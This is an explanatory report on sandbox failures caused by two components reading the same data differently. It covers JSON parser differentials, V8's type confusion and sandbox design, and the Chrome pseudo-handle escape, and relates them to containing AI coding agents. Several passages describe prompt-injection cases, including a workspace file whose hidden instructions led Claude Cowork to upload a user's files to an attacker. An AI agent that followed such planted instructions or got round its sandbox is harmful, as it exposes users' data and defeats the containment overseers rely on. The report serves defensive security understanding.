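# How mismatched readings of data have broken software sandboxes, and what this means for containing AI agents

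## What crosses a sandbox boundary, and how two sides can read it differently

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running inside it can read, change or contact. Web browsers use sandboxes to run scripts from web pages, cloud companies use them to keep one customer's programs away from another's, and developers of AI agents use them to contain the code that a language model writes and runs. The host is the trusted system outside the sandbox. It has the powers that the sandbox withholds, including access to the rest of the disk, the open network and stored passwords.

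In this report, "representation confusion" means that two parts of a system give the same data different meanings. It is one of many reasons sandboxes fail. One part of the system checks a value and accepts it, then another part interprets the same value differently and acts on that interpretation. Browsers, hypervisors, container software and the tools around AI agents have all had this problem.

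### Kinds of sandbox

The word "sandbox" is often used loosely. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a 2016 review of ten years of papers from five leading security and systems conferences, found 101 candidate papers, of which 49 used the term and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. The review defines a sandbox as "an encapsulation mechanism that is used to impose a security policy on software components". It uses "encapsulation" rather than the more common "isolation" because isolation can suggest components that share nothing, whereas sandboxed components often have to cooperate with the rest of the system to be useful.

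Sandboxes differ mainly in where they put the boundary between trusted and untrusted code. A language-level sandbox puts it inside the program, where both kinds of code run side by side and pass each other function arguments and objects. ADsafe, one of the review's examples, let web pages include third-party widgets. A verifier rejected any code outside a safe subset of JavaScript, and the accepted code interacted with the page through a small library.

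In a process sandbox, the operating system restricts a program without modifying it. Systrace, another of the review's examples, required a policy decision for every system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, uses the same general approach for the shell commands its model runs. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, those commands can write by default to the working folder and a temporary folder, and their network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against a list of approved ones. File paths and host names therefore regularly cross the sandbox boundary.

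Containers give a group of processes their own view of files, processes and network, usually on top of the host's kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude models run code for claude.ai users in a container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. A virtual machine goes further by running a whole operating system on simulated hardware, which a program called a hypervisor provides. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine with its own kernel and process table. The only parts of the user's disk visible inside it are a workspace folder the user picks and a folder of Claude settings.

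Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the option with the strongest separation. It also warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any sandbox with a writable project folder lets the agent alter the project. A coding agent that could not return code would be safe but useless, so every sandbox has openings, and someone has to decide what may pass through each one.

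Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one such opening. An agent in a cloud sandbox needs to send its work to GitHub, a site that stores code, but should never hold the user's real GitHub credential, so it gets a limited one. A proxy outside the sandbox verifies the limited credential, inspects the request (for instance, to confirm that it changes only the permitted branch of the project), attaches the real credential and forwards the request. Here the proxy is the checking side, which decides whether a value is allowed, and GitHub is the acting side, which then uses it.

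### One turn of an AI agent

An AI agent has several such openings in a row. The agent harness is the program around the model that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a final answer to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

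The request is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data that pairs names with values. In Bolin's example, the request names a tool, `shell`, and gives the tool's arguments as a string. That string is also JSON, and it specifies a folder and a command to run there, which displays a project's README file. Before any file opens, the harness parses the outer JSON and the JSON inside the string, and then a shell parses the command by its own rules.

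Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reduces the exchange with a sandbox to one call, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool's name and some input and returns a string. This interface leaves each side to interpret the input and the returned string.

A trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and an agent's turn has three of them.

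- Between the model and the harness, the model's text becomes an action. The harness has to work out which tool the text names and with what arguments, and whether the user's settings permit it.
- Between the sandboxed code and the host, the running command asks for files, connections and other resources. The kernel, a proxy or a hypervisor grants or refuses each request.
- Between the tool's output and the model's prompt, text from files and web pages that strangers may have written joins the user's own instructions. Anthropic's harnesses can inspect this material before the model reads it.

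*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that researchers who treat agents as a systems-security problem recommend putting even a company's own model on the less trusted side. They argue that a perfectly well-behaved model can still do damage when nothing around it limits its actions, while an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action. Anthropic came to a similar view in practice. An early version of its hosted agent service ran Claude's code in the same container as the access credentials, so prompt injection (text in material a model reads that the model follows as if its user had written it) only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The company moved the credentials out of the container.

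Some tool calls never reach a sandbox. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into a model, have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox also leaves out its file-editing tools, which follow separate permission rules, and MCP programs on the user's machine, which run with the user's full access. These calls have no boundary between sandboxed code and host, so containment depends more on the harness reading the request correctly.

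### When a boundary holds

The idea of two sides reading one value differently can be put exactly. Let x be the input that crosses the boundary. The checking side reads it as f(x) and the acting side reads it as g(x). Let P be the policy, a test that comes out true for whatever is allowed. The check computes P(f(x)). What happens in the world depends on g(x). The boundary therefore holds only if

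for every x, if P(f(x)) is true, then P(g(x)) is true.

A single x for which P(f(x)) is true and P(g(x)) is false is enough to break it.

The condition holds automatically if f and g are the same function, but it can also hold when they differ. The two sides may differ in ways that do not matter to the policy, such as the order in which they list a record's fields. They may even differ in ways that do matter, provided that the error always leads to refusal. But the condition must hold for every x, including a one-in-a-billion input that ordinary traffic might never contain. Code inside a sandbox chooses what it sends, and hostile code will deliberately send the input that the two sides read differently, so the rarity of a mismatch offers little protection.

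Take a paint shop whose mixing machine accepts orders as JSON records. This week the shop allows only blue. A program at the counter checks each order and passes the original text on to the machine. Somebody submits

`{"colour": "blue", "colour": "red"}`

Suppose the name "colour" appears twice in x, first with the value blue and then with the value red. The counter program keeps the first value when a name repeats, and the machine keeps the last. Then f(x) is an order for blue and P(f(x)) is true, so the counter accepts the order. But g(x) is an order for red and P(g(x)) is false, so the machine mixes red paint in breach of the policy. If the two values were swapped, the counter would refuse an order that the machine would have mixed in blue, which would inconvenience the customer but not breach the policy.

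Neither program has broken the rules of JSON. Under the standard, RFC 8259, the names within an object "SHOULD be unique" (Bray, 2017, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, edited for the Internet Engineering Task Force). In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation, not a requirement, and the formal grammar permits repeats. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable": many programs report only the last pair, others give an error, and some report every pair. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, filed a report claiming that the recommendation contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel standard for the same format, but the reviewer rejected it the next day.

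Real programs behave in each of these ways. Version 8.0.2 of the database MySQL kept the first value and discarded the rest. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked for it to keep the last value instead, and the request is now closed. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), the older JSON parser in the programming language Go keeps the last value, while its successor rejects repeated names. In the paint shop, a refusal by either side would prevent the mismatch, because the order would never be mixed.

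*Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) examines how common such disagreements are. It models each parser as a function, much as above, and uses a program to search for valid inputs that two functions turn into different results. In 24 hours, the program found 29,266 such inputs across 22 popular parsers. Some involved repeated names, but others involved different features, such as long whole numbers, which a parser might return intact, rounded, or cut down to a different number. Only 29 of the 231 possible pairs of parsers agreed on every input the program tried.

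Most differences between parsers will never affect a security policy, but some can be exploited. Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, compared 41 parsers and found discrepancies they judged exploitable in 59.7% of the pairs, a high figure for a format whose grammar fits on a page or two. They tested the parsers in a laboratory and did not estimate how often a mismatched pair sits on the two sides of a real boundary. Möller and colleagues cite a real case, CVE-2017-12635 (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), in which several JSON parsers interpreted the same input differently and an attacker could run code on the server as a result.

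### The forms it takes, and what does not count

JSON makes a convenient illustration because both readings are easy to write down. The same condition covers failures that look quite unlike one another:

- Wrong type: one part of a program treats data of one kind, such as a number, as data of another kind, such as a memory address.
- Reserved value: a number that the checking side takes for an ordinary one has a special meaning on the acting side.
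- Value changed after checking: the acting side reads a shared value again after the check, and by then it is different.
- Name pointing elsewhere: a file name passes the check, but the acting side follows it to a file in some other place.
- Live object passed instead of a copy: the host means to hand over plain data and hands over one of its own working objects, with that object's connections to the host intact.
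- Data read as instructions: text that entered the system as material to work on gets treated as a command to carry out.

Some of these cases stretch the notation a little. When a value changes after it is checked, x is best thought of as a place in memory that f and g read at different moments. Grouping the cases is still useful. Rashidi complains that researchers study check-then-use races and threats to agents' tool protocols in separate literatures, although both are instances of the same problem, validating a state and then relying on it.

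Misconfiguration differs from misreading because f(x) and g(x) agree, and the fault is in P or in the lack of any check. For example, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and if a required component is missing, commands run outside the sandbox unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. In both cases, there is no boundary at which data could be misread.

A sandbox can also fail when its filter reads the data correctly, as a flaw in Claude Cowork showed. Cowork's network filter approved traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs in order to function. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions. Claude mistook the file's contents for orders and uploaded the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter correctly identified the destination as Anthropic's server, but its permission was too broad. Anthropic has since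 repaired the flaw with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential.

That kind of repair would do little for the paint shop. Its owner could keep shortening the list of permitted colours, but as long as one remained, an order with that colour first and a forbidden one second would still get through, because the check reads the first colour and the machine uses the second.

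A few cases are hard to classify as either mismatched readings or misconfiguration. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, a path that begins with a single slash starts from the top of the file system, but in its permission rules for reading and editing files, the same path starts from the project folder. Anthropic documents the difference, but an administrator who copies a line from one list to the other will write a rule that doesn't mean what they intended. This belongs with misconfiguration because the mismatch is between a person and a program and concerns the policy itself, though the administrator could reasonably consider it a misreading.

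## Type confusion in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the redesign of its pointers

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact code format for the web) in Google's Chrome browser. It has long had problems with type confusion, in which a program treats one type of data as another, such as a number as a memory address. V8's developers still fix these flaws one at a time, but they have also built a barrier around the engine's memory that is meant to hold even after an attacker has exploited one.

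V8 runs inside a renderer process, the part of Chrome that displays a page and runs its scripts. According to V8's *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), every Chrome exploit caught in the wild from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process, and 60% of those flaws were in V8. Chrome confines the renderer in an operating-system sandbox, so an attacker who takes over a renderer normally needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

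### How V8 keeps track of types

A JavaScript variable can hold a number and later hold text, so the engine has to work out what each value is while the program runs. V8 does this partly with a single bit. *Pointer Compression in V8* explains that the engine stores each value in 32 bits and uses the last bit to distinguish small whole numbers from pointers, which give the locations of objects in memory. If the last bit is 0, the other 31 bits are the number itself. If it is 1, the rest locate an object by its distance from a fixed base address in V8's heap, the area where the engine keeps a script's objects. For example, a stored 20 (10100 in binary) is the number 10, while a stored 21 (10101) refers to the object 20 bytes from the base. Code that ignored the last bit could mistake a number chosen by a web page for an object's location.

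One bit is not enough to describe an object, so each object refers to a "map", or hidden class, which lists the object's properties and the exact position of each. V8's *Maps (Hidden Classes) in V8* gives the example of records of mountain peaks, which share a map if they have the same properties, added in the same order.

V8 also labels arrays by what they have held so far. V8's *Field Representations and Elements Kinds* gives the example of an array that starts as 1, 2, 3, which V8 labels as containing only small whole numbers. When the script adds 4.56, V8 relabels the array as one of floating-point numbers (numbers that can have a fractional part) and stores them as raw 64-bit values. When the script adds the letter x, V8 relabels it again, as an array of arbitrary objects, and stores references to them. The same bits in an array's storage could be a floating-point number or a reference,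 and V8 depends on the label to tell which.

These labels make V8 faster. Its optimising compiler, TurboFan, translates functions into machine code while the program is running and leaves out any test that the labels make unnecessary. In one of the V8 team's examples, a function returns the "cost" property of an object. Nothing has changed that property since the script first set it, so TurboFan skips the lookup and writes the value directly into the machine code. If a later line of the script changes the property, V8 has to detect the change, discard the machine code and go back to a slower version, because the machine code would still return the old value.

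In the terms used earlier, the compiler is the checking side and the machine code is the acting side. The compiler checks once, at compilation, and the machine code may then run a million times. Any later change that could make the compiler's conclusion false has to trigger a new check.

### When the compiler's assumption is wrong

An outdated cost only produces a wrong answer, but a similar mistake can corrupt memory. To show how, the V8 team invented a function that reads each element of an array, converts it to a number and, if the number is divisible by 3 or 5, writes a word to the same position. The function does not check again that the position lies within the array before writing, because it has just read from there.

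JavaScript lets an object define how it converts to a number, so the conversion can run code from the web page, and that code can shrink the array. The function then writes to memory that no longer belongs to the array.

The wrong assumption in this example is about the array's length. If it were about the array's label, the machine code would read floating-point numbers as references, or references as floating-point numbers, which is type confusion. Either mistake lets a script change memory that it should never be able to access. The team says that better automated testing and more careful programmers have almost eliminated this exact pattern, and that current flaws are subtler.

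The V8 team argues that rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust, whose compiler rules out most stray reads and writes, would solve only part of the problem. If a programmer had written the faulty function by hand, Rust would probably have prevented the flaw. But V8's own compiler may have generated the function. Rust's guarantees do not extend to the code that a compiler generates, so a compiler written in Rust could stay within its own memory and still produce machine code with a missing test.

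The team also considered switching off V8's optimising compilers, but this would remove only about half of the flaws that people have historically found and exploited in the engine, because the rest were in other components. Switching off the compilers and using a memory-safe language for everything else could work, but the team estimates that heavy computations would run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

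Memory tagging, a hardware feature that gives pointers and blocks of memory matching labels, also has problems. Scripts can discover the labels by measuring side effects of the processor's work, and V8's 32-bit pointers have no room for labels, so the whole heap would have to share one.

### Pointers that cannot lead outside

V8's flaws vary, but the team noticed that nearly all of them first corrupt memory in the same place, the V8 heap. The V8 Sandbox is therefore designed on the assumption that corruption will happen there, and it tries to stop the corruption from spreading to the rest of the process. *V8 Sandbox - Readme* assumes that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox at any time, even while other code is using it, and can also read memory outside it. The sandbox aims only to prevent harmful writes to that outside memory, so it does not keep a password stored elsewhere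 in the process secret.

To build the sandbox, V8 reserves one terabyte of address space (a range of addresses, most of which have no physical memory behind them) and puts the heap inside it. Next, the developers had to remove every raw pointer from the heap. For example, a script can ask for a buffer, a block of bytes to read and write. The object that represents the buffer used to hold the full 64-bit address of those bytes, and an attacker who overwrote this address could aim the buffer at any memory in the process. Now the object holds a 40-bit offset, and V8 calculates

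address = base + offset, where 0 ≤ offset < 2⁴⁰.

Since 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, every number that fits in the field leads to an address inside the region. An attacker can still write a false offset, but it will only lead to memory the attacker could already change. In the paint shop described earlier, this would be like connecting the mixing machine to only blue paint, so that a misread order might produce the wrong shade of blue but could not produce red.

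V8 also had to limit sizes, because a false 64-bit length could let an access that starts at a legitimate address reach memory far outside the sandbox. It caps them at 32 gigabytes. The stack, where a running program keeps track of which function called which, has to stay outside the sandbox because the hardware and operating system require it to contain full addresses.

Offsets do not work for objects that belong outside the sandbox. When a script creates a paragraph on a web page, Chrome makes the paragraph object in Blink, its page-display engine, and a small wrapper on V8's heap that the script uses to reach it. The wrapper used to contain the paragraph's address. *V8 Sandbox* (saelo, 2022) describes a design in which the wrapper contains an index instead, and the address is stored in a table outside the sandbox. An attacker can change the index but not the address. Unix systems handle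 open files similarly. A program refers to a file by number, and the kernel looks up that number in its own table.

The design also prevents a false index from pointing past the end of the table. A 128-megabyte table with 8-byte entries has 2²⁷ / 2³ = 2²⁴ entries. V8 stores the index in a 32-bit field and shifts it right by 8 bits before using it, which leaves 24 bits. Whatever number an attacker puts in the field, the resulting index is below 2²⁴.

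A false index might also select an object of the wrong type, and V8 would then have type confusion outside the sandbox, where it could do more damage. For this reason each entry has a type tag in the top bits of the address, which ordinary addresses leave empty. All the tags have the same number of ones. With four bits and two ones per tag, as in saelo's small example, there are six possible tags. When V8 expects an object with the tag 0011, it combines the entry with the inverse, 1100, by a bitwise AND, which keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one:

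- right type: 0011 AND 1100 = 0000
- wrong type: 0101 AND 1100 = 0100

If the type is right, the tag disappears and leaves a usable address, but if it is wrong, at least one 1 remains at the top, which makes the address invalid and crashes the program when it tries to use it. This works for every pair of types because all tags have the same number of ones, so any two different tags each have a 1 where the other has a 0. Fifteen bits are available for tags, enough for 6,435 types.

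The same operation performs the check and retrieves the address, so a programmer who skipped the check would not get a working address. The details have changed since 2022, and in at least one of these tables V8's source code now compares the tag with a range of permitted tags, so a single check can accept several types.

Type tags cannot detect a swap between two objects of the same type. For example, an attacker could swap the indices of two paragraphs. Under saelo's design, the surrounding application must ensure that such swaps are harmless. The design also calls for V8 to invalidate a table entry as soon as its object is gone. Each instance of the engine would have its own table, so that one thread cannot accidentally reach another thread's objects.

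Some of V8's own data is too sensitive to leave where an attacker could edit it. One example is bytecode, the compact instructions that V8's interpreter runs. In the "trusted space" design, V8 moves such objects out of the sandbox and accesses them through another table.

The team measured a slowdown of about 1% or less from these changes on two common browser benchmarks, Speedometer and JetStream. Most of the slowdown comes from the extra memory read for each table lookup. The sandbox needs a 64-bit system because smaller address spaces don't have a terabyte to reserve.

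### Testing with the attacker already inside

An inner barrier is hard to test if every test first requires a new flaw in V8, so the team emulates the flaw. A special build of V8 has a programming interface that lets test scripts read and change anything inside the sandbox, as an attacker typically can after exploiting a real flaw. The tester corrupts some data, lets the program continue and sees where it fails.

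The test mode treats it as harmless if the program crashes on an address inside the sandbox or stops because a safety check failed. It reports any access outside the sandbox as a violation. Reads count too, although the sandbox is meant to prevent only writes, because a flaw that permits an outside read sometimes also permits a write. This crash filter currently works only on Linux. Fuzzers, programs that automatically try huge numbers of unusual inputs, can use the same interface.

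Outsiders can therefore attack the barrier directly. Google began paying for sandbox bypasses on 4 April 2024, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, and that November it opened past reports for researchers to study. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) adopts Google's attacker model and looks for code outside the sandbox that unsafely handles data from inside it.

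The attacker model assumes that corruption starts within the heap, so it leaves out a few compiler errors that can damage memory elsewhere without corrupting the heap first. A later document in the same design series, *V8 Sandbox* (saelo, 2024), mentions mistakes in how the compiler assigns values to the processor's registers, and corruption of the stack.

### Counts that outside code still relied on

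Changing the pointers and sizes was not enough, because code outside the sandbox also read ordinary counts and lengths from objects inside it. The V8 team's example is a function that collects the names of an object's properties. It reads the total number of properties from the object and creates a list of that length. It then fills in the names of the properties stored directly in the object, reading their number from the object too.

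The second count should never exceed the first, and before the sandbox existed, code could reasonably rely on that. But both counts are inside the sandbox, where an attacker can change them so that the second is larger. The function then writes past the end of the list, which is outside the sandbox, into memory that the sandbox is supposed to protect. The attacker does this without forging a pointer, by changing data that the function could trust before the new boundary separated them. To prevent this problem, the 2022 design already required programmers to validate any such data before using it.

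The team replies that these bugs are much easier to prevent than the original ones. Nearly all the sandbox violations known in 2024 were simple errors, such as a missing bounds check or the use of memory the program had already freed. One extra check fixes the function above, and Chrome's hardened version of the C++ standard library would already have stopped the bug. Memory-safe languages also help, because the faulty code is handwritten, not generated by V8's compiler. The team hopes the sandbox will eventually be easier to defend than V8 itself.

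This is more persuasive about the difficulty of each bug than about the number of bugs. Every function outside the sandbox that reads a value from inside is another place where the two sides can interpret it differently, and Chrome has a great deal of such code. The team acknowledged in 2024 that it had very few sandbox bugs to generalise from. Checks also have to work against an attacker who can change a value again immediately after it has been checked.

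The 2024 design document describes a mode in which the processor would block writes outside the sandbox while compiled scripts are running. This would catch some compiler errors and any 64-bit sizes that the developers had overlooked. But the property-name function is ordinary C++ code, which could still write outside the sandbox in the simpler version of this design, so the function would still need its own check.

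Speed is the other difficulty. V8 enters and leaves sandboxed code so often that a switch should take about as long as a function call, but switching with protection keys, an existing mechanism, can take more than 100 processor cycles. V8's hardware support is still marked as experimental in the source code.

### The sandbox and V8's flaws in 2026

Chrome has enabled the V8 Sandbox by default on 64-bit systems since about 2022. When Google added the sandbox to the reward programme in 2024, the team described that version of Chrome as a kind of beta release and said it still had to resolve some issues before the sandbox became a strong boundary.

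That work was still under way at the start of 2026. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team spent the last quarter of 2025 reducing the number of known issues and removing false alarms from its fuzzing. The team also built a verifier to ensure that approved bytecode cannot corrupt memory outside the sandbox when it runs. The verifier had not yet shipped, and the team planned to use it only where it would not slow V8 too much.

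The developers have also kept strengthening the engine inside the sandbox. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) describes a change to "holes", internal placeholder values that scripts should never see. Holes had caused security problems when they leaked out, so V8 now stores them in a way that stops the program if anything tries to access one.

Attackers have not lost interest in V8. On 10 November, Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counted eight Chrome flaws that attackers had exploited before Google patched them in 2026. There were also eight in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). At least four of the eight from 2026 were in V8:

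| Patched in 2026 | Flaw | Published description |
|---|---|---|
| March | CVE-2026-3910 | Inappropriate implementation |
| June | CVE-2026-11645 | Out-of-bounds read and write |
| September | CVE-2026-85046 | Type confusion |
| September | CVE-2026-87491 | Out-of-bounds write |

The March description comes from Rapid7 (2026), and Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* lists that flaw as exploited. The June entry comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*. The September entries come from two articles by Paganini (2026), *Google fixes the sixth actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* and *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026*.

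Only one of the four is labeled "type confusion". More of them could involve it, since a wrong assumption about a type can cause an out-of-bounds write, and Google usually withholds the technical details of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

The V8 Sandbox is supposed to force an attacker to find a second flaw before the first becomes useful. It does not reduce the number of flaws in V8, so the small drop from 60% in 2021 to 2023 to four out of eight does not show that the sandbox has achieved little. To judge whether it works as intended, one would need to know whether the attackers of 2026 had to get past it and, if so, how they did. The public descriptions do not include this.

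The total number of bugs that Google fixes is an even worse measure, because AI now helps it find many more. In July, Paganini (2026) reported in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* that Google had fixed 1,072 Chrome security bugs in two releases with the help of AI models, more than in the previous 23 combined. One 2026 Chrome update, whose release notes FreeBSD reproduces, fixed two type confusions in V8 alone, with no indication that anyone had exploited either. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the Chrome team was responding to the surge in reports partly by looking for architectural defences, which make whole categories of bugs less likely and less harmful.

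## A reserved number that Chrome and Firefox mistook for an ordinary handle

Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* (2025) describes an espionage campaign whose operators used a flaw, CVE-2025-2783, to escape the operating-system sandbox around Chrome's renderers. A renderer sent Chrome's trusted process a number that Chrome treated as an ordinary handle to one of the renderer's own resources, but that Windows interpreted as a reference to part of the trusted process. Exploiting the flaw did not depend on corrupting the trusted process's memory.

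### Why a browser passes handles between processes

*Sandbox*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, uses the term "broker" for the trusted process that acts on behalf of sandboxed ones. In Chrome, the broker is the main browser process. It starts each renderer, sets its restrictions and carries out the requests that the policy allows. The designers assume that a renderer is running malicious code almost from the moment it starts. Renderers check some of their own requests against the policy before sending them, but only to save time, and the broker does not rely on the result.

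On Windows, a renderer has so few rights that it can open almost nothing by itself. It still needs files, shared memory and other resources to display a page, so the browser process opens nearly all of them and gives the renderer handles to them. A handle is a number that stands for a resource managed by the operating system, such as a file or thread. Each handle also carries specific rights. One handle to a process might only let its holder wait for the process to exit, while another might give full access to the process's memory.

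A handle's number has meaning only within one process. Handle 84 might be a font file in the renderer and something else in the browser process, so the broker cannot just forward the number. Instead it calls the Windows function `DuplicateHandle`, specifying the process that holds the original handle, the handle's number in that process, and the process that should receive the copy. Windows finds the resource and creates a new handle to it in the receiving process.

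This works in both directions. When a renderer sends a handle, the broker specifies the renderer as the source, and Windows interprets the number in the renderer's context. The broker also relays handles between processes that lack the rights to copy them themselves.

### Numbers that mean "this process" and "this thread"

Windows reserves a few negative numbers as pseudo handles. The number -1 means the current process and -2 means the current thread (a sequence of instructions that a process is running). A program can use these numbers to refer to itself without first opening a real handle. What they refer to depends on which process or thread uses them, just as "I" depends on the speaker.

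The number -1 is also `INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE`, which some Windows functions return when they fail. Microsoft's *I accidentally performed an operation on INVALID_HANDLE_VALUE, and it worked* (2023) describes a program that tries to open a file for another process, fails, and does not notice the error. The program then asks Windows to copy handle -1 to the other process. Windows interprets -1 as the current process, so the copy gives the other process full control over the program. The article speculates that a developer chose the error value for the current process because no real handle could ever have that number.

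About a year and a half before Kaspersky caught attackers using -2, one reader commented below the article that copying it by accident was about as dangerous.

Chrome's developers already knew about -1, and their message-passing code checked for it but not for -2. When a renderer sent -2 as a handle to relay, the broker had Windows copy it, which produced a real handle to the broker's own thread. The broker then passed that handle to the renderer, which gave the attacker control of a process outside the sandbox.

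Suppose a clerk gives an office manager a form requesting "a copy of the key to my office", and the manager takes the form to a locksmith. If the locksmith thinks "my" refers to the person who delivered the form, the locksmith will copy the key to the manager's office, and the manager will give that copy to the clerk.

In the notation of the first section, x is -2. Chrome read it as a handle the renderer already held, f(x), while Windows read it as the broker's thread, g(x). The policy allowed the renderer to pass on a handle it already held, but would never have allowed it to have a handle to the broker's thread.

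Windows treats the two reserved numbers differently. Yannis Juglaret, a Mozilla developer, tested them after the attack and reported the results to Microsoft in a message included in the bug record *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue*. If a program copies -1 from another process, Windows returns a handle to that process, but if it copies -2, Windows ignores the stated source and returns a handle to the calling program's own thread.

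A renderer that sent -1 would therefore have received only a handle to itself, which it could have had anyway. The check for -1 was still useful when the broker sent a handle, because it stopped the broker from giving away a handle to its own process by mistake. But when a handle came from a renderer, the check blocked a number that was harmless, while Chrome still accepted the harmful one.

### A filter in the wrong place

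An older part of Chrome's message-passing system did reject -2. Chromium (2018) explained in a source code comment that the developers had added a filter for all known pseudo handles because these numbers caused crashes during fuzzing, when the "remote" process was really the same process. According to the comment, in normal use Windows would always refuse to copy a pseudo handle from another process.

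Juglaret's tests showed that this was wrong for both -1 and -2, but the belief was reasonable. Microsoft's *Process Handles and Identifiers* describes the pseudo handle for the current process as "valid only for the calling process", which sounds as if Windows would reject it from any other process.

Chrome's newer message-passing library, ipcz, lacked the full filter. The comment may have contributed to this, since it described the filter as a way to keep the fuzzer running and gave no security reason to copy it into new code.

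Alex Gough of the Chrome security team wrote the repair, *Avoid receiving or sending sentinel handle values* (Gough, 2025), which moved the old filter into shared code and applied it to handles that ipcz sends or receives. The filter rejects every number from -12 to -1. The older code's developers had found no official documentation of which pseudo handles exist, so they set the limit at -12, the furthest number from zero that fuzzers had shown to cause trouble. The filter has almost no risk of rejecting a real handle, because real handles do not fall in this range.

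The new filter is still a list of known bad values, though a much better one. Its lower limit comes from testing, so it depends on the fuzzers having found every reserved number that matters.

### The campaign and the repair in Firefox

Kaspersky detected the attacks in March 2025. Media outlets, universities, government bodies and financial institutions in Russia, among others, had received personalised emails inviting them to the Primakov Readings, a forum for scientists and policy experts. Opening the emailed link in Chrome was enough to infect a computer. Kaspersky's researchers were puzzled at first because the exploit escaped the sandbox without doing anything "obviously malicious or prohibited".

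Kaspersky's researchers recovered the sandbox escape but not the exploit that should have run before it to take over the renderer. They linked the attackers' tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly known as Hacking Team. Kaspersky could not determine who had commissioned the operations, according to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*, and Memento Labs did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.

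Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 134 for Windows. The release notes, quoted in *Google Releases Urgent Chrome Update to Thwart Espionage Exploit* (Truță, 2025), list a single security fix and describe the flaw only as an "incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances".

Mozilla's developers read Chrome's published patch and looked for similar code in Firefox, which does not use ipcz. They soon found some and began writing a fix before they were sure how the Chrome attack worked. Firefox's code rejected the handle values 0 and -1 but accepted -2. Juglaret (2025), in *Avoid duplicating pseudo-handles in ipc_channel_win.cc*, borrowed Chromium's range of reserved numbers and added a replacement for `DuplicateHandle` that rejects any number in that range. Programmers who use the replacement don't have to remember a separate check.

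Mozilla (2025) announced the flaw on 27 March as CVE-2025-2857, three days after the date on Gough's patch. Mozilla rated it critical and said it affected only Firefox on Windows. The advisory mentions real attacks only in connection with the Chrome flaw.

Juglaret argued that Microsoft should also change Windows so that `DuplicateHandle` refuses to copy -2 from another process. This would protect every program that uses the function, even if its developers had never heard of the problem. Microsoft replied that it planned to clarify the documentation, and Juglaret understood that the behaviour would stay the same. Microsoft's *DuplicateHandle function (handleapi.h)* now says that a program copying either of the two pseudo handles should name itself as the source. Changing the function could have broken older software that relied on it, but leaving it alone means each developer has to know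 and follow the rule.

### The confused deputy

In computer science, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operating system let it write there. Users could also tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

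The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Chrome's broker was in a similar position when it asked Windows to copy -2. It was acting for the renderer, but Windows interpreted the number as if the broker were acting for itself. In its first public description of the Firefox flaw, Mozilla wrote that attackers could "confuse the parent process into leaking handles". That description is preserved in the change history at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

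Hardy considered having the compiler reject dangerous file names. Rejecting everything in the system folder would have blocked some legitimate uses. Rejecting only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Chrome's check for -1 had the same problem, because it covered only the one dangerous number its developers had in mind.

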